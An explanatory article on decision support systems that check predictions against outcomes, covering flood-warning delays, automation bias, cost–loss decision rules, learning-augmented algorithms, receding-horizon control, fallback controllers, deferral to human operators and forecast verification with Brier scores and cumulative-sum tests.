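# Decision support systems that verify AI predictions and act quickly when they prove wrong

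## How a decision system checks its predictions against events

A decision support system is software that turns data and predictions into a recommendation or a default action for a person or an agency. Flood agencies use such systems to decide when to warn a town, traffic control centres use them to set signals and speed limits, and ambulance dispatchers use them to recognise a cardiac arrest during an emergency call. The predictions may come from an AI model trained on past data, a physical simulation, a fixed rule or a human forecaster. All four are sometimes wrong, so some designers have the system compare each prediction with what then happens, which forecasters call verification. They also leave someone enough time and authority to change the action before the error causes harm.

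### The cycle

The cycle has six steps: predict, decide, act, observe the outcome, compare, correct. In an invented example, a town floods when its river reaches 3.0 m. A forecasting model predicts a peak of 2.0 m for the coming night, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A flood would need a peak at least two standard deviations above the forecast, which has a probability of about 2.3% if the errors are normally distributed. The duty officer decides that this risk is too low to justify an evacuation and leaves the sirens off. Later, an upstream gauge records much more water than the model predicted for that hour, which implies a peak of 3.0 m. A person or a program now has to notice the one-metre gap, work out what it means for the forecast, and get the officer to reconsider the sirens.

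The gauge estimate also has some error, so the best new forecast lies somewhere between the two figures. Data assimilation calculates exactly where, by correcting a running forecast with new measurements weighted by their reliability. How likely a flood must be before the officer should act is a separate question, which depends on how much harm would come from acting when there is no flood and from failing to act when there is one. The timing of the comparison is important to the cycle because it took place before the water reached the town. If the officer had waited for the flood itself to prove the forecast wrong, the comparison could only have helped with the next storm.

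Engineers call this structure feedback control and used it long before AI. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heater on or off. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to early drawings of remotely operated machines, in which readings flow from sensors to a controller, instructions flow back to the machine, and a person is somewhere in the circuit. It argues that deployed decision systems have no such return path, because data come in from many places and a decision goes out, but nobody routinely sends the result back. Whatever its makers call it, a system has a feedback loop only if it compares its predictions with the results.

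Frederica Darema of the US National Science Foundation extended feedback to large simulations. In *Dynamic Data Driven Applications Systems*, Darema (2004) recalls that the idea came to her in the early 1980s, during oil-exploration calculations that ran for hours or days on supercomputers. The term dates from around March 2000, when the foundation held a workshop on the subject. The workshop's report, *Dynamic Data Driven Application Systems* (Darema, Douglas and colleagues, 2000), described two recent failures, both involving physical simulation rather than AI. Meteorologists had misjudged the track and size of a storm that hit cities from South Carolina to New England that January, partly because their models could not take in changing winds once a run had started. In May, a controlled burn near Los Alamos turned into a wildfire within a day, and no simulation could use live conditions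 to follow it.

A dynamic data-driven application system uses measurements to correct a simulation while it runs, and uses the simulation to direct further measurement. In the river town, the system would respond to a disagreement between gauge and forecast by taking more frequent readings or sending a crew to the tributary where the forecast is most uncertain. Darema considers this link to the measuring equipment one of the features that take the idea beyond ordinary real-time control.

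### Three delays that add up

A correction has to arrive in time, and three delays stand in the way. The error has to become visible, someone or something has to decide what to do about it, and the new decision has to reach the road sign or the phone. The delays run one after another, so the condition is

*time to see the error + time to decide + time to deliver < time left before harm*

with enough to spare for people to act on what they hear.

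*ETL 1110-2-540* (1996), a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers technical letter on flood warning, defines the maximum possible warning time as the time from the start of the storm until the stream reaches flood stage. It then subtracts the time needed to observe conditions, acquire the data, analyse them to prepare a forecast, and disseminate the warning. The formula has no separate term for an official's hesitation.

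The first delay can come from waiting for a gauge to send its readings. The US Geological Survey (USGS) typically records river levels every 15 minutes but sends them by satellite only every one to four hours, or every 15 minutes in high water. Suppose the water in the invented river takes five hours to get from the gauge to the town, the officer needs an hour to decide, and the alert takes half an hour to reach residents. On the slow schedule, a reading may wait four hours. The total is then five and a half hours, and the correction arrives half an hour after the flood. On the fast schedule, a reading waits at most 15 minutes, so the total is at most an hour and three quarters, which leaves the town at least three and a quarter hours to move.

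The other two delays depend on people and channels. In February 2017 human officials feared that the emergency spillway of Oroville Dam in California might fail, and three counties evacuated, but the flood never came. Sorensen and Mileti (2018), in *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation*, interviewed the officials and surveyed residents. They found that a lack of hazard maps, planning scenarios and pre-written messages partly explained the slow decision. Modern channels also delivered warnings more slowly than some researchers and emergency managers had supposed, and social media played a minor part.

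When harm is seconds away, a warning must arrive quickly to be useful. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system of the US West Coast, detects a quake automatically and sends alerts ahead of the shaking. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role* reports that alerts sent through the federal channel between October 2019 and December 2021 often arrived after the intense shaking. Many took more than five seconds or never arrived, while phone apps delivered alerts in less than five. The Congressional Research Service later softened "often did not arrive" to "may not arrive". *Latency and geofence testing of wireless emergency alerts* (2023) reports a median delay of 6 to 12 seconds, fast enough to have given some places far from the epicentre of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake a few seconds' notice. For flood warnings, a twelve-second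 delay matters less than how many people the alert reaches. The US communications regulator, the FCC, ran 38 tests in which 91.1% of volunteers inside the target areas received the alert, so about one in eleven would not have received a correction.

An agency can use any time it saves to give people longer to respond, or to let the forecaster wait for more data and produce a better forecast. Waiting for another reading reduces the time people have to respond. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers leaves the choice to the forecaster's judgment.

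### Who decides, and how reliance goes wrong

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action, or can change it, before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use the phrase only for the person who must approve, whom they compare to a gate because nothing happens without approval. They compare a person who only watches to a switch, because the system acts unless that person steps in. Under the rule "evacuate if the officer approves," the officer is a gate. Changing the rule to "evacuate in ten minutes unless the officer objects" makes the officer a switch. One person can hold both roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who overrides a wrong reading from a diagnostic system and also reports the pattern of errors to those responsible for the system as a whole.

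A gate delays every action, a switch works only while someone is watching, and neither guarantees a check. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) says that an approval that has become routine provides no oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), considers a person's mere presence unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, because the operator also needs time to react and real authority to override. In the river town, the system proposes no evacuation when the forecast is 2.0 m, so the officer has nothing to approve. A gate can stop a false alarm, which is a warning that no event follows, but to catch a miss, an event that no warning preceded, someone has to compare the forecast with the gauge.

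Over-reliance means following an automated prediction when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring one when it is right. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026) separate reliance from trust in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* because people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. An operator can follow a system exactly as often as it is right and still do worse than the system alone. Suppose the system is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the operator follows it on 80 chosen at random. On average, the operator accepts 16 wrong answers, rejects 16 right ones and is correct on 68 questions. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues argue in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making* that the operator has to know which suggestions to accept.

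Reliance on a system is hard to measure because nobody can tell whether a person who agreed with the system from the start relied on it. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) account for this by recording each judgement before and after the advice. A control-room log that holds only the final action cannot show whether the operator relied on the system.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues coined the term in studies of pilots and flight management systems. Their definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, covers errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the automation did not flag it. The officer who goes home because of the 2.0 m forecast makes an error of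 omission.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers, treats over-reliance as worse than under-reliance. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on the existing standard of care, while one who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This reasoning does not apply to floods, because an officer who ignores a correct flood warning falls back on existing practice, which may provide no warning before the water arrives.

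### Why most alerts for a rare event are false

Operators who doubt an alert often have a good reason. The table uses invented numbers for one detector applied to two kinds of event. It detects 90% of the events and raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases where nothing happens.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Floods after a storm | Queues at rush hour |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 10 | 300 |
| Correct alerts | 9 | 270 |
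| Misses | 1 | 30 |
| False alarms | 99 | 70 |
| All alerts | 108 | 340 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 8% | 79% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. It differs tenfold because the 990 storms without a flood offer so many chances for a false alarm. In general,

*positive predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))*

where the base rate is how often the event happens. To make even half of the flood alerts correct, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.9%.

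People find it hard to judge how likely a positive result is to be true. In breast cancer screening with 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity and a base rate of 1%, only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer, and von Felten and colleagues note that even physicians mistake the sensitivity for this probability. One remedy psychologists have proposed is to present the figures as counts out of 1,000. Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest that much over-reliance is the same mistake, with users taking the system's hit rate for the probability that a particular alert is true. They had not yet tested this idea when they published it.

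Dotson and Peters (1990), in *Hydrologic Aspects of Flood Warning*, describe a milder case on a real stream. They applied a simple automatic rule, with no AI in it, to 29 years of flow records from Beaver Creek in Nebraska. The rule raises an alarm whenever the flow at an upstream gauge passes 200 cubic feet per second. It would have raised 45 alarms for 16 floods, so 36% of them would have been true. It would have caught every flood, though for two of them the alarm would have come after the flooding had begun. With a trigger of about 350 cubic feet per second, 70% of alarms would have been true, but only 53% of floods would have had half an hour's warning, down from 69%. The catchment is tiny, and Dotson and Peters meant the example as an illustration, not a design. Even so, it clearly shows that reducing false alarms can shorten the lead time, which is the time between a prediction and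 the event it concerns.

### Traffic and disasters

How often events happen also determines how soon anyone can tell whether a system works. A traffic centre that forecasts travel times every five minutes gets 288 outcomes a day from one stretch of road, each within minutes of the forecast, so a persistent error shows up the same morning. In Fujimoto, Barjis and colleagues (2018), *Dynamic Data Driven Application Systems*, Wentong Cai calls a real-time traffic simulation's forecast useless unless live data keep recalibrating the model.

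Beaver Creek flooded about once every 22 months. An agency would need about 20 floods, or some 36 years of records, to have a reasonable chance of distinguishing a detector that catches nine floods in ten from one that catches seven. By then it would have replaced the software several times. Agencies can pool records from many rivers and check quantities that vary every day, such as the level at the upstream gauge. But a model that does well when the river is at 1.5 m may still fail at 3.0 m. A successful response can also distort the record, because if sandbags hold the river back, the log will show a warning but no flood.

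### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show what follows from stated costs and error rates, but not whether they match those of a real control room. Controlled experiments can show what makes people follow a wrong prediction, because the experimenter knows which predictions are wrong, but the participants are rarely professionals. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that figures from a simulated system do not carry over directly to practice. Verification records show how accurate forecasts were, but not what anyone did with them. Field deployments include the operators and the consequences, but traffic and weather change at the same time as the software, so the cause of an improvement is often unclear. Incident reports give real delays, sometimes to the minute, but only for cases that somebody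 thought worth investigating. Sorensen and Mileti doubt that their findings, from a slow emergency in rural areas and small towns, would hold in a large city. Surveys record what agencies say they use and rules state what agencies must do, but an agency can report using a system and comply with the rules even if the system corrects no errors in time.

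## Theory: how to act on a prediction that may be wrong

### The cost–loss rule

The duty officer in the river town left the sirens off because a flood had a probability of only about 2%. To judge that decision, suppose that evacuating costs $2 million whether or not the river floods, and that it would prevent $20 million of the harm from a flood. Damage that an evacuation cannot prevent, such as ruined floors, is the same either way and drops out of the comparison. Write *C* for the cost, *L* for the avoidable loss and *p* for the probability of a flood. Evacuating costs *C* and staying costs *pL* on average, so the officer should evacuate when *pL* is larger than *C*, or

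*p > C / L*

The threshold for this town is 2/20, or 10%. At a 2.3% chance of flooding, staying has an expected loss of $460,000, far less than the $2 million cost of evacuating. The officer therefore chose correctly on the information available, even if the town floods that night. Weather forecasters have used this cost–loss rule for decades. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, cites Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977) as its sources for the rule.

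An agency that follows the rule will often act on events that do not happen. A town that always evacuates at exactly 10% will do so unnecessarily nine times in ten and still break even. Many agencies wait for much more certainty than that. In *Why Do Disasters Still Happen, Despite Early Warnings?*, Da Costa (2026) draws on a reconstruction of the forecasts and official responses before Luxembourg's July 2021 floods to argue that most warning systems allow evacuations or road closures only once conditions cross a formal threshold, when it is often too late. The cost–loss rule also sets a threshold, but it applies to the probability of the event, so an agency can act while the outcome is still uncertain.

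Under this rule, an agency should sometimes ignore a detector. Only 8% of the hypothetical flood detector's alerts (nine of 108) were correct, just under the town's threshold. Evacuating at every alert would cost $216 million and prevent $180 million of harm. A larger town with the same evacuation cost and $30 million to lose in each flood has a threshold of 6.7%. It would prevent $270 million of harm for the same $216 million, so it should act on the alerts.

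Forecasters summarise this comparison as relative economic value:

*value = (cost of best fixed policy − cost with forecast) / (cost of best fixed policy − cost with perfect forecast)*

A fixed policy means always acting or never acting. A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and a forecast that makes things worse has a negative value. The detector scores −0.2 for the first town and about 0.19 for the second. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which covers six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, and *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) both report this value for a range of users, using the best result from many probability thresholds for each user. According to the road-icing study, this is the maximum potential value. An agency must choose its threshold before the winter starts, so it can expect to do somewhat worse.

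Trying other thresholds makes sense because *C/L* is the best one only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that floods follow about one in ten forecasts of 10%. If floods follow 15% of the forecasts that put the risk at 5%, the town will stay put when it should leave. A forecasting system can have good average scores and still lead to bad decisions. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared an AI weather model with the physical simulation that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs. The two performed about equally well on standard scores for temperature. But in their simulation of growers who decide 15 days ahead whether to protect their crops from frost, using the AI model cut costs by up to 15% for hardy crops and raised them by up to 11% for crops that mild cold can damage.

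The researchers found no published cost figures for such decisions, so they had to invent plausible ones, and their simulated growers always chose the option with the lowest expected cost. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a real farm would save, but they are a good reason for an agency to compare forecasting models at its own threshold before it picks one.

### Acting now or waiting for the next reading

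The cost–loss rule treats each decision as the officer's last chance, but another gauge reading is usually on its way. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend the rule to two steps. Acting later costs more than acting now, and the next forecast will be more accurate. Let *q* be the probability that the next forecast will justify acting, and *r* the probability of a flood if it does not. The officer should act now when

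*cost now < q × cost later + (1 − q) × r × L*

Suppose another storm has a flood probability of 20%. This is twice the threshold, so under the simple rule the officer should evacuate. But suppose the next reading has a 25% chance of raising the probability to 74% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 2%. (The two outcomes average 20%, as they must if the forecasts are calibrated.) Suppose also that evacuating later, in the dark, would cost $3 million. Waiting then costs 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 0.02 × 20, or $1.05 million on average, while evacuating now costs $2 million, so the officer should wait.

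This result depends on the late evacuation working as well as the early one. If some roads are under water by then and the late evacuation prevents only half the loss, waiting costs $2.9 million and the officer should evacuate at once. As a third option, the officer can spend $100,000 now to call in bus drivers and open the shelters, which would let a later evacuation work as well as an early one.

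| Choice at a flood probability of 20% | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Evacuate now | $2.0 million |
| Wait without preparing | $2.9 million |
| Prepare now, decide after the next reading | $1.15 million |

Preparing is worthwhile if it costs less than the probability of needing it times what it would then save, which here is 25% of $7.4 million, or $1.85 million. Preparing also beats evacuating now if it costs less than $950,000. Its cost includes any cost of sending the drivers home again. A cheap first step is therefore best when the officer can undo it at little cost, when the next reading could well change the decision, and when the step preserves the option of acting later. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) adds that an agency should take an action that costs nothing and can only help, without needing a forecast.

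To use the two-step rule, the officer must know how much the forecast is likely to change. Jewson and colleagues show that for calibrated forecasts with normally distributed errors, the variance of the change equals the old error variance minus the new one. In the first storm, the forecast peak was 2.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the next forecast will have a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the change has a standard deviation of √(0.25 − 0.09), or 0.4 m. A late evacuation costs $3 million and is justified only if the flood probability is at least 15%, which would require the next forecast peak to be at least about 2.69 m. The officer can therefore calculate in advance that the next forecast has roughly a 4% chance of justifying an evacuation.

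Jewson and colleagues tested their method against three simpler ones. It always did at least as well on synthetic forecasts. On real forecasts it gave better decisions overall, although the best simpler method beat it in some settings. The method also needs a record of how quickly forecasts improve, and that speed varies from place to place. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on sending aid ahead of storms, cites 48-hour track errors nearly twice as large in the western Pacific as in the Atlantic. Some forecasts improve only shortly before landfall, while others settle early and leave little reason to wait.

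### When nobody knows how good the prediction is

Sometimes an agency has a prediction but no reliable probability. Computer scientists who study *algorithms with predictions* ask what the agency can still guarantee. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, revised from a 2018 conference paper) answers this for the rent-or-buy problem.

A flooded town needs a pump for an unknown number of days. It can rent one for 1 a day or buy one for 10. If it knew the number of days in advance, it would buy at once for ten days or more and rent otherwise, so the lowest possible cost is the number of days or 10, whichever is smaller. A purchasing rule is judged by the ratio of its cost to this lowest cost. Its *consistency* is the highest possible ratio when the prediction of the number of days is right, and its *robustness* is the highest possible ratio however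 wrong the prediction is.

Following the prediction blindly has a perfect consistency of 1 but no robustness. If the model predicts five days but the town needs the pump for 100, the town keeps renting and pays 100 instead of 10. The town could instead ignore the prediction, rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. At worst, it would then pay 19 when 10 would have been enough.

Kumar and colleagues combine the two with a number λ between 0 and 1, which the town sets lower the more it trusts the prediction. If the model predicts a need of at least *b* days, where *b* is the purchase price in days of rent, the town buys at the start of day λ*b*. Otherwise it keeps renting and buys only if the need reaches day *b*/λ. With *b* = 10 and λ = 0.5, the town buys on day 5 or on day 20.

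If the model correctly predicts a long need, the town pays less than λ*b* in rent and then *b* for the pump. The total is at most (1 + λ)*b* and the lowest possible cost is *b*, so the ratio is at most 1 + λ. If the model correctly predicts a short need, the town only rents, which is the cheapest option.

A wrong prediction can make the town overspend in two ways. If the model predicts a long need and the need ends on the day the town buys, the town has spent up to (1 + λ)*b* when renting would have cost only λ*b*. The ratio of spending to lowest cost is (1 + λ)/λ, or 1 + 1/λ. If the model predicts a short need and the need lasts until day *b*/λ, the town has spent up to *b*/λ on rent plus *b* on the pump, when the lowest cost was *b*. The ratio is again 1 + 1/λ.

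For λ = 0.5, the guarantees are 1.5 and 3. The ratios are slightly lower if we count whole days. The town pays 14 instead of 10 after a correct long prediction, 14 instead of 5 after a false long one, and at most 29 instead of 10 after a false short one.

| Rule for the pump | Highest ratio if the prediction is right | Highest ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the prediction | 1 | no limit |
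| Ignore it and buy on day 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

*On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) credits Wei and Zhang (2020) with proving that this trade-off is the best possible, meaning that no fixed purchasing rule can improve one guarantee without weakening the other. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proof is exact only as the purchase price becomes large, which is why counting in whole days makes a small difference here.

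Most predictions are only somewhat wrong, and Kumar and colleagues also prove a bound that grows with the size of the error. If the model predicts 12 days and the town needs eight, the town pays 14 instead of 8, which is 1.75 times as much and within the bound of 2.5. Zhao and colleagues warn that in some other problems, a rule with the best possible pair of guarantees can still do badly after a small error.

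The town must also choose λ before it knows how wrong the prediction is. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) replaces this single setting with a probability for each case. If a calibrated model gives a long need a chance of 80% or less, the town rents for ten days before buying. Above 80%, it buys sooner, after about three and a third days at 90% and about one day at 99%. The expected ratio is then at most 1.8.

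The improvement depends heavily on calibration. If the stated probabilities can be off by ten percentage points, the bound rises to as much as 2.16, which is worse than the 2 a town can guarantee without a prediction. The 1.8 is also an average, and a single confident mistake can cost far more. A town can limit that damage by assuming a larger calibration error than it expects. Assuming an error of ten percentage points caps the worst case at about 4.3 times the lowest cost but weakens the average guarantee.

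*Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (Cui and Dinitz, 2026) drops the assumption that predictions are calibrated. It uses predictions that give a probability for every possible duration. This helps if, for example, a repair will take either two days or 20, because the average of 11 would be misleading. The town finds the best day to buy according to the prediction, then waits about √*b* days longer, or roughly three for the pump. A second rule makes the purchase earlier if the prediction gives almost no chance of the need lasting that long. The extra cost stays on the order of √*b* when the prediction is right and *b* log *b* when it is arbitrarily wrong. Cui and Dinitz prove that no method with the first guarantee can improve on the second.

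All these guarantees concern money. A town can tolerate paying three times too much for a pump, but a limit on the cost ratio is of little use if the mistake is a missed evacuation. To guard against such mistakes, a system needs to correct its actions along the way or keep them within fixed limits.

### Replanning at every new measurement

Drainage gates and traffic signals need new settings every few minutes, which gives a controller many chances to correct itself. Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, uses every one of them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes a loop of four steps:

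1. Measure the current state.
2. Predict what will happen over a fixed period ahead, the horizon, and find the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.
3. Carry out only the first action.
4. Measure again, move the horizon forward by one step and repeat.

Replanning helps only while there is still time to correct the mistake. Suppose the river town has a storage basin with room for 100 units of water, and a six-hour storm begins. The model predicts an inflow of 10 units an hour, 60 in all, so the operator keeps the outlet closed. After an hour, 25 units have arrived. At that rate the total will be 150, so the operator replans and releases 10 units an hour for the remaining five hours, which leaves the basin exactly full when the storm ends. If the operator had kept to the first plan for four hours, the basin would already be full and would have to release 25 units an hour. If the river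 below can carry only 15 units an hour, the town would flood.

*Dynamic Active Fleet Sizing of Heterogeneous UAV Relays for Post-Disaster Communication Networks* (2026) applies the same loop to drones that restore communications after a disaster. The controller forecasts demand several steps ahead, deploys drones for the first step, and then plans again from the actual message backlog and the drones' remaining energy.

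*On the accuracy of the model predictive control method* (Angelov, Domínguez Corella and Veliov, 2025) proves a limit on how far a model predictive controller can stray from the plan it would have made with perfect information. The limit depends on the average of the errors in measurement, prediction and calculation over all steps, so an occasional larger error raises it only slightly. For some problems the limit shrinks in proportion to the average error, but for others it shrinks with the square root, so cutting the average error to a quarter only halves the limit.

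The proof assumes that the errors at every step stay below a fixed size, and the error in a forecast that misses a flood entirely may well exceed that limit. *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (2026) has a related gap. Its controller, which decides how far to open the economy during an epidemic, relies on replanning to correct deviations. The study leaves uncertain model parameters and measurement errors to later work with more cautious designs, which either plan for a range of outcomes or keep a safety margin around the plan.

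Studies also often leave out computing time. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026), a study of urban drainage, uses receding-horizon control with a 30-minute horizon and a physical simulation of the sewers as a near-optimal benchmark. The benchmark has error-free rain forecasts and unlimited time to calculate. It is a useful ceiling for comparing other controllers, but a city could not expect to match it, because real forecasts contain errors and the water keeps rising during the calculation.

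### Switching to a simple trusted controller

A replanning controller still relies on its prediction model at every step, and the model may have errors that more measurements do not fix. Runtime assurance therefore adds a fallback, a simpler rule or plan that takes over when the main system looks unreliable. Before each action, a monitoring program works out the worst state the main controller could cause before the next check, and whether the fallback could still keep the system within its limits from there. The main controller continues if the fallback could do so; otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, while it can still succeed.

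In the basin, the main controller might be an AI model and the fallback a rule that opens the outlet to the safe maximum of 15 units an hour. Suppose two hours of the storm remain, the check runs once an hour and the inflow can never exceed 30 units an hour. At worst, the AI model keeps the outlet closed for the next hour and the basin gains 30 units. The fallback would then limit the gain in the final hour to 15 units. The AI model can therefore stay in control as long as the basin holds no more than 55 units. If it holds 60, the fallback has to start now, and the level will reach at most 90.

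On these assumptions the basin cannot overflow, however bad the AI model is. The designer does not need to know how the model works or how often it fails, which makes the approach attractive for systems that nobody can fully test. But the guarantee can fail if the assumed figures are wrong. If the inflow reaches 40 units an hour, a basin that starts at 60 overflows even if the fallback runs from the start. Planning for an inflow of 40 would prevent this, but the fallback would then have to take over at any level above 35, so the town would lose much of the benefit of the AI model in ordinary storms.

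Switching also takes time. If the outlet needs half an hour to open, the highest level at which the AI model can stay in control falls from 55 to 47.5. Zhao and colleagues note that a guarantee for a system that switches partway through must include the penalty for moving from one controller's state to the other's. They also caution that a guarantee proven for one design does not automatically apply to a fallback that resembles it. Choosing at random between a risky controller and a safe one does not limit the worst case if the risky one's worst case is unlimited, even if it is used only half the time.

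Zhao and colleagues add that a deployed system needs an early sign of trouble, a fixed constraint or a fallback that it can reverse, because the final error shows up too late to help. The water level in the basin is a good early sign because a gauge can measure it directly. A safety guard, which is similar to runtime assurance but simpler, is a fixed rule that changes or blocks an automated action that breaks a stated limit. Interstate 24 in Tennessee has such a guard for the speed limits that an AI system proposes.

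### Passing a case to a person

A fallback needs a limit that a program can check. An ambulance dispatcher listening for signs of cardiac arrest has no water level to watch, and the best alternative to the automated answer may be the dispatcher's own judgement. In *learning to defer*, the system learns from past cases which ones to leave to a person. For each new case it estimates its own probability of error and the person's, and it passes the case on when

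*person's error probability × cost of an error + cost of asking < system's error probability × cost of an error*

The penalty for asking includes the delay. If a missed cardiac arrest is worse than a false alarm, the designer can penalize the miss more heavily.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 calls are clear and 20 are noisy or confused. On clear calls, the system is wrong 2% of the time and the dispatcher 5%. On unclear calls, the system is wrong 30% of the time and the dispatcher 15%. On average, the system alone would make 7.6 errors and the dispatcher alone would make 7. If the system handles the clear calls and passes the rest to the dispatcher, they make 4.6 errors in total. The combination does at least as well as either one alone, as long as the estimated error rates are correct and asking the dispatcher takes little time or effort.

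The dispatcher's error rate is the hardest figure to estimate, partly because working with the system can change it. A dispatcher who receives only the difficult calls may get tired or lose practice on ordinary ones, and in experiments, people judge differently after seeing an automated answer. If the dispatcher's error rate on unclear calls rises to 35%, the dispatcher and the system together make 8.6 errors, one more than the system would make alone.

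Some designs avoid the estimate. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant for power-grid operators by Marot and colleagues. The assistant raises an alarm in advance when its confidence in an action is low, so that the operator has time to take over. This is easier to build than a system that learns to defer, because it needs no data on the operator's mistakes. But the assistant can hand over a problem that the operator is even less able to solve, and it raises no alarm when it is confident and wrong.

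GridOptions, another AI tool that Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe, gives grid operators evidence for and against several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. The operator takes part in every decision, so there is no need to choose which cases to pass on, but this takes more of the operator's time.

Shen and colleagues show how better probabilities can help to ration that limited time. They study a queue of cases whose urgency is uncertain, such as medical scans waiting for a doctor. If the model only labels each scan urgent or not urgent, the doctor has to take scans with the same label in random order. Calibrated probabilities can rank the scans more finely, and they prove that this reduces the harm caused by delay. But ranking does not increase the number of doctors or dispatchers. During a major storm every dispatcher is busy, so each question delays more of their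 other work. The deferral rule then gives people a smaller share of the cases, just when the system is likely to face conditions that were rare in its training data.

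## Theory: how to detect and correct wrong predictions from outcomes

An agency needs error rates and calibrated probabilities to apply the rules for acting on a forecast, and it can estimate both only by comparing earlier forecasts with what happened. The same comparison can show that a forecasting model has started to go wrong, and the agency can use it to correct a forecast while a storm is still under way.

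### Scoring a record of forecasts

For yes-or-no warnings, verification starts with four counts: hits, misses, false alarms and quiet cases, which had neither a warning nor an event. The share of correct predictions is a poor summary when events are rare. The hypothetical flood detector that caught nine of the ten floods was correct for 900 of 1,000 storms, but a rule of never warning would be correct for 990. Forecasters therefore often ignore the quiet cases and divide the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. On this measure, the detector scores 9/109, or about 8%, and the rule of never warning scores zero.

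For probabilities, a common measure is the Brier score, which the US meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Here is an invented week of queue forecasts:

| Evening | Forecast probability of a queue | Queue? | Squared error |
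|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Tuesday | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Wednesday | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Thursday | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| Friday | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The model's average score is 0.062. To judge whether that is good, the traffic centre needs a simple baseline. If queues form on 30% of evenings, forecasting a 30% chance every evening would have scored 0.17 in the same week. The model's score is 64% lower, which forecasters call a skill of 0.64, but five evenings are too few to rule out luck.

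The Brier score gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If the true chance of a queue is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, which is better than 0.25 for a forecast of 50% or 0.30 for a forecast of 0%. But for rare events, almost any low forecast scores well. If one storm in 100 causes a flood, a forecaster who always answers 0% scores 0.01 and one who always answers 1% scores 0.0099, so a flood model that scores 0.01 may be worthless.

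To check calibration, an agency groups its forecasts by stated probability and counts how often the event followed. This takes many forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 10% chance of flooding ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no floods. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a forecaster who always gives the long-run average is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to act.

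### Detecting a run of errors

A yearly score can hide a model that went wrong last week. One way to notice sooner is to raise an alarm whenever a single error is unusually large, for example more than three standard deviations. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace this rule to Walter Shewhart's work on factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. They note that it can be very slow to find small changes, because it ignores all earlier observations. The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds the evidence up:

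*S = max(0, previous S + error − k)*, with an alarm when *S > h*

The error is the outcome minus the forecast, divided by the usual standard deviation of such errors. The allowance *k* pulls the sum down after each forecast, so ordinary errors, which average zero, rarely build up. The sum never falls below zero, so a long good record cannot mask a later decline. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, five successive errors give:

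| Forecast | Error | Error − *k* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 (alarm) |

None of these errors would have exceeded a limit of three standard deviations. The sum was last at zero after the first forecast, so the problem probably began with the second, and the errors since then average 1.7 times the usual error. If the usual error is 10 cm, the operator can add 17 cm to the next forecasts until someone finds the cause. This correction tends to be slightly too large, because unusually large errors are more likely to set off the alarm. A second sum with the signs reversed catches forecasts that run too high.

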